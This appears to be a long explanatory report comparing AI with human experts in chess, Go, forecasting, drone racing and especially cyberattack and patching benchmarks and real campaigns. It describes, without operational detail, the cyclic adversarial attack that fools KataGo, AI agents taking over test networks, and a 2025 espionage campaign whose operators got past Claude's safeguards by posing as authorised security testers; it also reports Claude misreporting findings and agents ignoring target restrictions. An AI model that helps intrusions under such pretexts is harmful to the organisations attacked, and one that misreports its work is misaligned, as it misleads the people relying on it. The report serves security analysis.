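Thinking time made more difference than which piece Leela gave up. In slow games, giving up a rook instead of a knight lowers the estimated break-even rating by about 200 points. Playing with 90 minutes instead of three lowers it by about 600. A player rated 2,400 with an extra rook would be about level with Leela in a slow game but could expect only about 5% of the points at blitz. Delays that give human defenders time to think may therefore help a lot, even if the attacker uses the same time to plan.

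Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the public challenge that produced the queen-for-knight result. The challenge offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Strong players had little success against Leela until the organisers allowed an extra second a move, and even then only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished ahead, by 20–14. Leela's performance was more than 100 points lower at the slower speed, but most of the slower games came later, so practice may explain part of the drop.

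Extra material also helps only if the defender makes very few mistakes. In Jerusalem, everyone who won after starting a rook ahead had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some people lost with 90–92%. The winners mostly found ways to simplify the position.

A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online games, did something similar with an advantage of two bishops and two knights. The reader, a near-beginner who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, won within about ten attempts by exchanging pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that it was practical to check each one. Defenders can improve their coverage in the same way. For example, a hospital that switches off remote access it doesn't need has fewer lines of attack to check.

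These figures may make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning stop playing or choose a harder game, and that many copy the program's fast pace. The Jerusalem match avoided some of this by offering prize money and using real boards. But many of the match's players were young and probably better than their ratings, which would make Leela look weaker than it is. Chess also limits Leela's chances to regain material, whereas an attacker on the internet can steal money and rent more computers.

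### Superhuman programs with exploitable weaknesses

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, is far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo, and those programs won more than 97% of their games against it. Under the Elo formula, that would put them about 600 points above KataGo, but they do not play Go well and win by luring KataGo into serious blunders. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that a player who beats a champion is stronger in general, which does not hold for programs trained to exploit one opponent.

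The best-known method is the cyclic attack. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save those stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training.

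*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix the weakness: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, repeatedly training it against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same cyclic trick. Majumdar and Chavan's model showed how much time defenders save when one repair blocks a whole family of attacks, but the Go defenders could not make such a repair even though they knew the family.

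Go should be an easy case for defenders, since its rules never change and KataGo is so strong. An AI that looks for fraud or network intrusions could have weaknesses like KataGo's, and its accuracy on ordinary cases would be a poor guide to them. Adding a second AI might not help much, because the attack on KataGo also worked against other Go programs. The backup for an AI detector should therefore be a different kind of safeguard.

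The attackers could play KataGo as often as they liked, which was an important advantage. A bank can deny criminals this advantage by keeping its detector private and limiting repeated attempts, but these measures do not work if the detector is an open-weight model, because attackers can practise on their own copy.

Human defenders could also exploit weaknesses of this kind in a superhuman attacker. But they would first have to find one, and they usually can't test a criminal's model thousands of times. A real attacker could change its method after the first failure, whereas KataGo kept making the same mistake.

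### Forecasting

A Go program can practise on millions of games, but a forecaster sees each political crisis only once. An attacker would need to forecast how a government or company might respond to its actions.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest to forecast a wide variety of events. The forecasting site Metaculus also compares professionals and bots more directly. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in spring 2026 and 20 in the second quarter of 2025.

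Metaculus scores forecasts on a logarithmic scale. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means, for example, that one side gave the actual outcome a 61% probability and the other gave it 50%. A lead of 0.26 points would mean 50.1% against 50%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

The AI victory in the Cup is compatible with this near-tie. In Metaculus's comparison, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places overall, down from nine the season before. The Cup adds up points over many questions, which probably helps entrants that can research all of them and keep their forecasts up to date. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) likens such tournaments to exhibition matches and estimates that an AI can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour.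 De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose agent answered one question by reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

Having more bots did not produce better forecasts. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, because the weaker bots made the team's forecasts worse. An attacker with many copies of an AI still needs a way to tell which of the copies' suggestions are good.

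The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also puts AI close to the best people, in this case people with excellent forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of ForecastBench's questions are about things like football scores and temperature records, and that the AIs may be partly copying prediction-market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its first objection matters for attacks because planning one means asking what would happen if the attacker did one thing or another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists such conditional forecasts among the abilities that researchers still need to test.

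The near-tie fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. But bots were far behind only a year earlier, so it is too soon to tell whether their improvement is slowing. If the claim is right, bots should level off only slightly above the professionals over the next few seasons.

### Drone racing

Physical control is another area where AI and the best people are close. In 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a championship in Abu Dhabi, becoming the first autonomous drone to beat human champions in an international competition, according to ESA (2025). At the next championship, in January 2026, the human world champion, Minchan Kim, raced against a different team's drone, which had set the event's fastest autonomous lap, according to City AM's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous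 Flight* (2026). They had won four races each when the drone clipped a gate in the last race and could not recover, DroneDJ (2026) reports.

Kim's win in a single series is weak evidence of who is better, though DroneDJ took it as a reminder of the value of human instinct. Two equally good racers would reach four wins each in 27% of such series. If the drone had a 60% chance of winning each race, they would still reach four wins each in 23% of series.

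A crash is also worse for a racer than it might be for an attacker, who could send many drones at once. But in a race, unlike in air combat trials, nobody tries to shoot the drone down.

### Attackers choose the game

In all these contests, the organisers fix things that a real attacker could change. For example, a chess grandmaster knows when the game has begun and which pieces the opponent has, and the rules forbid the opponent from stealing the grandmaster's notes or cutting off the power. A real attacker can choose whom to attack, when and how.

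Because attackers can choose where to attack, average performance is a poor guide to the danger. Suppose a company has eleven possible ways in, ten with a 2% chance of success for an attacker and one with a 40% chance. The average is about 5%, but an attacker who can tell which one is weakest has a 40% chance. The print-server attacker of September 2026 could pick organisations that had not yet fixed a published flaw, so it did not have to outthink anyone.

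Unlike chess players, defenders can also restrict a stronger opponent's options before an attack begins. A bank, for example, can stop accepting payment orders by telephone or delay large transfers by a day, provided the attacker cannot bypass the rule.

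## Laboratory tests of AI hacking and repair

A hacking test gives an AI more freedom than a board game does. The testers choose the target and the goal, but the AI can use any method, including ones the testers never thought of. The tests range from single puzzles to simulations of whole companies. The more realistic tests are better evidence about real attacks, but it is harder to compare an AI's results on them with those of human experts, because few organisations can spare a skilled team for days.

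| Kind of test | Example | What counts as success | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single puzzle | AISI's 95 narrow tasks | Retrieving a hidden piece of data, the "flag" | Measured times for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest |
| Known flaw | CyberGym, 1,507 past flaws | Crashing the program but not its repaired version | People already knew of every flaw |
| Unknown flaw | FrontierCyber, 226 challenges on current products | Reaching a set goal with no planted flaw to find | Difficulty predicted in advance, no human times |
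| Working exploit | ExploitBench, 41 flaws in one browser component | Up to 16 degrees of control over the program | People knew or strongly suspected that each flaw allowed full control |
| Whole network | The Last Ones, a 32-step attack | Taking over the entire network | An estimated 20 hours of expert work |

### Puzzles that experts can already solve

Before April 2025, no model could solve any of AISI's expert-level puzzles. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached a similar level. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

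AISI also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take an expert. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, as of February 2026, the horizon of the best models had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

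Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had few human timings for them. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, the models solved so many tasks that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon. Even a perfect score on puzzles that experts can solve shows only that an AI has matched the experts in quality, not by how much it exceeds them.

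Puzzles are better for comparing speed and cost. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent with people on 54 puzzles. The agent was 11 times faster overall and cost $109, compared with $17,218 for the human labour. Its speed advantage varied with the difficulty of the puzzles.

| Difficulty | Agent's total time | People's total time | Agent's speed relative to people | Agent's cost advantage |
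|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 18 minutes | 237 hours | 799 times as fast | 3,803 times cheaper |
| Easy | 7.4 hours | 7.2 hours | About equal | 8 times cheaper |
| Medium | 8.3 hours | 98 hours | 12 times as fast | 115 times cheaper |
| Hard | 10.5 hours | 9.6 hours | Slightly slower | 68 times cheaper |
| Hardest | 4.8 hours | 3.1 hours | About two-thirds as fast | 10 times cheaper |

The agent's whole speed advantage comes from two of the five difficulty levels. People also took an oddly long 237 hours on the very easy puzzles, and the clock may have kept running while nobody was working on them. The cost saving is more convincing because it appears at every level. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company behind the agent, so they had an interest in a good result. Today's models would probably do much better on the hard puzzles than this agent did.

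### Finding flaws in real code

In CyberGym, a model reads a description of an old flaw in a program and has to write an input that crashes the program. The research organisation Epoch AI regards this test as nearly saturated, since the leading models succeed more than 95% of the time if crashes caused by other flaws also count. It is harder to test whether a model can find a flaw that nobody has described, because unless testers plant a flaw, they can't be sure there is one to find.

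Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore examined software makers' use of Mythos Preview on their own products. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had supplied up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the makers were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

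Results from the widely used program curl are some evidence that they would have. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview then found only one more flaw, which was minor, and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE also claims that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

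Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview may be as good at finding flaws as an elite human researcher, but that its practical gain over earlier AI is unclear. Its main improvements are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Both save defenders work, because they have to check each report before repairing anything.

In Irregular's FrontierCyber, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, attempted the same challenges on real products, so their results are more directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

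| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so below the Elite class the testers' predictions were a poor guide to what is difficult for AI. A company could similarly misjudge which of its products are safe. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile devices. This fits the hidden-flaw version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but the two AIs may have differed only in how often they found such flaws. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol would eventually have found them with more searching.

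### Turning a flaw into an attack

An attacker who finds a flaw that crashes a program still needs an exploit to take control of it. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to make the program do what the attacker wants. Writing one can take an expert weeks, because modern software has protections meant to turn an attempted takeover into a mere crash.

Mythos Preview advanced most in building exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, into one index. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some early comparisons found the two models equal, partly because they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

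Scores depend on how much help the model gets and how many tries it is allowed. ExploitBench and a similar test, ExploitGym, both give the model a description of the flaw at the start, but ExploitBench leaves the standard protections on while ExploitGym switches them off. Anthropic gave its models eight attempts at each of 405 programs that manage money on the Ethereum network, all of which had been exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded against all of them. Counting one success in eight attempts as a pass is a reasonable way to measure the threat from attackers, because they lose little when an attempt fails.

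A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, so this benchmark, like the puzzles, can no longer measure progress.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra took control of the part of a common browser that runs websites' code, but the testers had switched off the barrier that normally confines that part. In ordinary use, the attacker would need a second flaw to get past the barrier. OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra attacked a hardened browser, suggest that such a barrier makes an attack harder but not impossible.

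### Attacks on whole networks

A real intrusion involves many steps, and a model that is good at each of them may still lose track of its plan. AISI therefore builds "ranges", simulated networks where the AI works alone from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial site, and Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research and follows many of the recommended security practices.

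| Range | Model | Complete takeovers | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens a run |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens a run |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens a run |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens a run |
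| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens a run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Median cost $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median 73.1 million tokens, $168 |

Failed attempts often completed many of the steps. On The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. AISI found that the models' performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens would have done better.

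The results on Zero Energy changed much more abruptly. GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but it failed every time on Zero Energy. Its successor succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9 adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Even so, a defender watching only the number of takeovers would have had almost no warning of this change.

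GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but this does not prove that it always would. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools to find a way in. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Irregular runs a separate set of ten long attack scenarios. GPT-6 Astra completed 59% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27%. Epoch AI reports a figure of about 37% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Two testers using different scenarios have found a large jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

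### A network with nobody watching

No human or AI defender fought back in any of AISI's ranges. Zero Energy's computers had automatic protection, but *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that nobody was there to investigate an alert or remove the intruder. AISI had also turned off one built-in Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the network lacked the latest security updates. Some other differences from a real company made the attack harder, because the network had no cloud services, neglected old machines or employees to deceive, all of which can give an attacker a way in.

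A model that completes every attack on an unguarded network could still fail most of the time on a well-guarded one. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping each step in time. The model would then complete only 0.95^32, or about 19%, of its attacks. If the chance at each step were 1%, it would complete about 72%. Nobody has measured the chance of detection on these test networks. If a defender only read alerts the next morning, the chance of stopping a five-hour attack in time would be close to zero.

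An attack's success also depends on how well the AI hides. The older ranges did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so the models had no reason to try to hide. Irregular tested evasion separately, and it was the one skill that hardly improved. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 51% of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra 52%, although Astra reached 100% in both of the other categories of short tasks. This is encouraging for defenders who monitor their networks, but a success rate of about half is already enough for an attacker who can make many attempts.

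The goal in Zero Energy was to take control of one protected part of the network, so the result does not show whether a model could stay there for months or do serious damage. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A skilled person might correct an AI's mistakes, so the published success rates could be too low for the two working together. AISI plans to test entry from outside and movement within the network separately, because the setup error in Zero Energy made them hard to distinguish.

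### Automatic repair

Researchers have tested AI less thoroughly as a defender than as an attacker. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about defence, and it tests how well models write rules for detecting attacks, not how well they repair flaws. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) found that defenders were using AI to detect threats but seldom to decide which flaws were urgent or to fix them, and concluded that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term. The review is already out of date in places, since it set aside attacks on cryptography as beyond AI's abilities.

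The largest public test of repair is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source programs totalling 54 million lines of code. Between them, the systems found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). In the semi-final a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

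These totals combine seven systems, so no single team did as well. Guo and colleagues mention that systems from the competition also found and repaired zero-days that nobody had planted. In the final, the systems found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11 real ones. The planted flaws measure coverage better because the organisers knew how many there were.

The competition accepted a patch if it stopped the known attack and the program still passed its tests. That standard may be too low. Zheng Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, collected 209 past flaws from 20 software projects. The developers who fixed these flaws had also written new tests to check their fixes. Three AI repair systems produced patches that passed the old tests and stopped the known attack, but more than 40% of those patches failed the developers' new tests. Some missed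 the cause of the flaw, so a slightly different attack might still work. Others violated the program's specification or handled bad input in ways the developers had not intended, which may be an annoyance rather than a security hole.

The finding shows why extra attempts help attackers more than defenders. An attacker who makes eight attempts can see which one worked, but a defender who generates eight patches that all pass the available tests may have no way to tell which ones are good. This is the problem of unclear feedback that the NCSC's Dave Chismon described. A defender with access to a model that is good at building exploits could reduce the problem by having the model attack each patch before anyone installs it.

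Some security problems can be fixed by changing a setting, without new code. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to look for wrong settings in a test copy of its own research platform, and reports that it found and fixed several real problems. Wrong settings are often quick to correct once found, so a better search may be most of what defenders need for such problems.

### Attack and repair on the same code

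To learn whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, researchers need to test it in both roles on the same software. Andy Zhang and colleagues did this in *BountyBench* (2025), using 40 flaws that companies had paid rewards for, drawn from 25 real systems. An AI had to find, exploit or patch each flaw. When the AIs were told what the flaw was, Anthropic's Claude Code exploited 57.5% and patched 87.5%, while OpenAI's Codex, running the o4-mini model, exploited 32.5% and patched 90%. Finding flaws was much harder, with a best score of 12.5%.

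Once told what was wrong, these two tools were better at repair than at attack. This may be partly because their makers built them as programming assistants. The researchers' own agents did about equally well at repair and attack. The results predate the large improvement in exploit building in 2026, and the test for a successful patch was open to the weakness that Yu and colleagues found.

Francesco Balassone and colleagues (2025) let AI attackers and AI defenders compete in 23 contests. Each side had to protect its own machine and break into the other's. The table shows how the defenders' success rate falls as the definition of success becomes stricter.

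| Result | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attacker gets in | 28.3% |
| Defender patches a flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patches a flaw and keeps the service running | 23.9% |
| Defender keeps the service running and prevents every intrusion | 15.2% |

More than half of the successful patches no longer counted as successes once they also had to keep the service working. For a hospital or a bank, the third and fourth rows matter more than the second, because a patch that shuts down the payment system causes some of the harm an attacker would.

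These contests do not refute the view that AI favours attackers, although Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who include Balassone, cite them as doing so. The difference between 28.3% and the two lower figures was not statistically significant, but with only 23 contests, even a substantial advantage for the attackers could have gone undetected. The contests do show that whether AI appears to favour defence depends heavily on what the defender must keep working.

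### Which tasks have earned the word

The case for calling AI superhuman is strongest on cost. Nobody has published how long a human team would need for Zero Energy, but the AI's cost of $168 can be compared with human pay. At the rate of about $49 an hour that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues use for human experts, $168 pays for less than three and a half hours of one person's work. No expert could plausibly do the original research needed to break into a hardened network with no known way in, and carry out the attack, in that time. This would hold even if the hourly rate were considerably wrong.

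The price is also falling outside the leading laboratories. The Decoder reports that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which reached a similar level to Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. Low prices make it affordable to run many copies at once, but AISI and Irregular mostly tested single runs, so their results do not show whether a hundred copies in one network would help each other or set off more alarms.

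The claim about speed holds only for some tasks, since AI has been far faster than people on some puzzles and slower on others. The 45 minutes recorded in the AI Cyber Challenge is fast for writing a patch, but DARPA did not give human programmers the same task.

Superhuman quality is the hardest claim to demonstrate, because most tests use flaws that people have already found. The best evidence for it is Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK. Mozilla's experience with the same model does not support it, and neither does GPT-6 Astra's failure on Irregular's Elite challenges. In repair, the AI systems that Yu and colleagues tested still fell clearly short of the standard set by human developers' own tests.

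## Records of real cyberattacks and of how fast defenders respond

AISI's test networks had nobody defending them. Real victims usually have some defenders, though many are short of staff and behind on security fixes, so records of real attacks are better evidence of how AI attackers fare against ordinary security. But these records cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and most published ones come from companies that sell security products or AI.

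### The PaperCut campaign, hour by hour

GreyNoise, which watches attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, has published a timeline of the print-server campaign of August and September 2026. GreyNoise believes the attacker speaks Russian. The attacker's agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its security advisory |
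| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker opens an empty workspace and downloads the advisory and the software |
| 31 August, 16:09 | A newly built tool lists 462 servers that may be vulnerable |
| 31 August, 16:35 | The attacker sets up a small practice network |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign starts and reaches 78 organisations in its first hour |
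| 1 September, 23:12 | The day's last break-in, with more than 223 servers compromised |
| 2 September, 15:45 | The last break-in recorded, for a total of at least 440 servers |

PaperCut's fix gave the attacker a starting point, because the AI could compare the old and new versions of the software to work out what had been wrong. The AI had its first real victim 3 hours 55 minutes after the attacker opened the workspace. According to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, GreyNoise said the agents did the overwhelming majority of the tasks by themselves, with a handful of apparent human interruptions.

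GreyNoise traced the 440 servers to 395 named organisations in 48 countries, but could not identify the owners of some servers. The attacker collected login details from 280 of the servers and deeper system secrets from 147, but took full control of the network at only 12 organisations. Some of these 12 had not fixed two Windows flaws from 2021. At others, the print server already had full administrator rights, so breaking into it gave the attacker control of the whole network. In at least one case, a Cloudflare web filter stopped the attack before the attacker got in.

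The figure of 12 may overstate how good the victims' defences were. The attacker left many victims alone for days after breaking in, and GreyNoise attributes those delays to the attacker's own inaction. Where the agents took full control, they needed 5 to 144 minutes.

The agents also did not always follow their instructions. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, starting with Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on that list, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil.

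### Two earlier campaigns

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators bypassed Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of security firms carrying out authorised tests. They chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and deciding to attack.

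Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its findings. Some security experts doubted the 80–90% estimate, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a Chinese-speaking attacker who went after more than 460 targets, partly with an AI agent and partly by hand. In the only recovered agent session, from May 2026, the agent tried to exploit a known flaw in one product and gave up because the flaw worked only with certain settings. It then picked a more widespread product, with 25,209 copies visible in China, and sampled about 100 of them. Three ran a vulnerable version, but the agent got into none of them because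 the pages it needed were behind a login.

| Campaign | Targets | What people did | Confirmed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, September 2025 | About 30 organisations | Chose targets and approved the main steps | A handful of intrusions |
| Unit 42's case, May 2026 | More than 460, by AI and by hand | Gave the agent its task and ran separate attacks themselves | None by the agent; by hand, data from 3 organisations and control of 11 servers |
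| PaperCut, August–September 2026 | Any vulnerable print server outside 28 countries | A handful of interruptions | 440 servers, and full control of 12 networks |

These cases do not show a steady improvement in AI. Both 2026 campaigns used DeepSeek models, and they probably differed mainly in the flaws they targeted. The PaperCut flaws worked on hundreds of servers, whereas the flaws in Unit 42's case needed settings that the targets did not have. Unit 42 thinks the agent failed narrowly and would have succeeded against weaker settings.

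Automation also hurt the attacker in Unit 42's case. The agent started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed the attacker's tools, target lists and session logs on the open internet, where Unit 42 read them.

### Attacks that begin before the patch

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tracks time-to-exploit, the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. The average was 63 days in 2018–19. It fell to 44 days, then 32, then 5 in 2023, according to Information Security Buzz. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025, meaning that attacks came before the patch on average.

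AI agents cannot explain most of this decline. The average had already fallen below zero in 2024, and the first largely automated campaign known to Anthropic took place in September 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's yearly review, Kutscher (2026) writes that the company does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

Another Mandiant figure shows how attackers can speed up without AI. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a second group, which steals or encrypts the data. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

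The time-to-exploit average also mixes flaws that attackers exploit as zero-days with flaws they exploit only after the patch is out. Of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant studied, 97 were zero-days and 41 were first exploited after the patch, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024). A change in these proportions can move the average even if attackers get no faster at exploiting either kind. Suppose they exploit zero-days an average of 10 days before the patch and other flaws an average of 40 days after it. If 70% of the flaws are zero-days, the overall average is 5 days after the patch. If the share rises to 85%, the average becomes 2.5 days before the patch.

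Installing patches faster does nothing against attacks that come before the patch, so defenders need other safeguards there, but it does help with flaws that attackers start exploiting later. CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 12% of those 41 flaws from 2023 within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, or 5, 12 and 23 flaws. The PaperCut attacker, who started four days after the advisory, was therefore quick by 2023 standards, but such speed was not unheard of. The number of victims that one attacker reached within two days is more remarkable.

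Exploited zero-days had not become much more common by the end of 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 that year, within the yearly range of 60 to 100 over the previous few years. It counts only the cases that somebody detected and disclosed.

Older figures are less reliable than recent ones. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, criticises another tracker of exploitation times for starting its series in 2018, when almost nobody kept records of which flaws attackers were using. With so few people watching, the first recorded attack on a flaw may have come long after the first actual one, which would make the early times look too long and the later speed-up too steep. Mandiant's series may have some of the same bias, although the company could draw on its own investigations.

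### Defenders who do more and still fall behind

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which organisations should fix first. A study of more than 13,000 organisations by the telecoms company Verizon found that they completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days, CyberScoop reports. The study's data stop at the end of October 2025, according to CPO Magazine, so the stronger AI models of 2026 did not contribute to the decline.

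The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives the totals for Qualys's data. Each instance is one flaw on the list found on one machine. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |
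| Fixed within 28 days | About 216 million | About 343 million |

Defenders fixed about 59% more instances within four weeks than they had the year before, but the number of instances grew by 78%. This is a very large example of the overloaded queue in the mathematical models. Verizon suggests there may be a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process can go while people sort the flaws, wait for maintenance periods and approve each change. The figures fit a limit on speed better than a limit on total output, because output rose while the median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days. Abbasi concludes that only automatic repair can close the gap. Qualys sells tools for managing and patching flaws, so it gains if customers agree.

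The nine-day figure and Verizon's 43-day figure probably measure different things. A company may patch its typical machine in nine days but take six weeks to patch the last one, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Either pace would have been too slow for PaperCut, where the main campaign began on the fifth day after the advisory. If PaperCut's customers patched at the typical pace, more than half of them were still exposed that day.

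Noticing an intruder also takes days. Organisations that discovered a break-in themselves in 2025 took a median of about nine days to do so, according to Help Net Security, which is 90 times as long as the PaperCut attacker's slowest full takeover. Organisations that learned of a break-in from someone outside took a median of 25 days, up from 11 the year before.

The damage is also becoming harder to undo. Kutscher reports that ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's data and demand payment, now target backups and the systems that control them. Help Net Security describes one case in which attackers wiped millions of backup files from cloud storage. Kutscher advises companies to keep backups outside their main login system, in storage that nobody can alter. Such backups would help against both human and AI attackers.

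### Why a person has to approve the repair

In September 2026, Dave Chismon pointed out that defenders get unclear feedback and work on live systems. They therefore cannot simply answer AI attackers with AI of their own. Martin reports that Chismon began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attack poses technical problems and defence political ones. Chismon added that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's computers and a botched defensive action that does the same.

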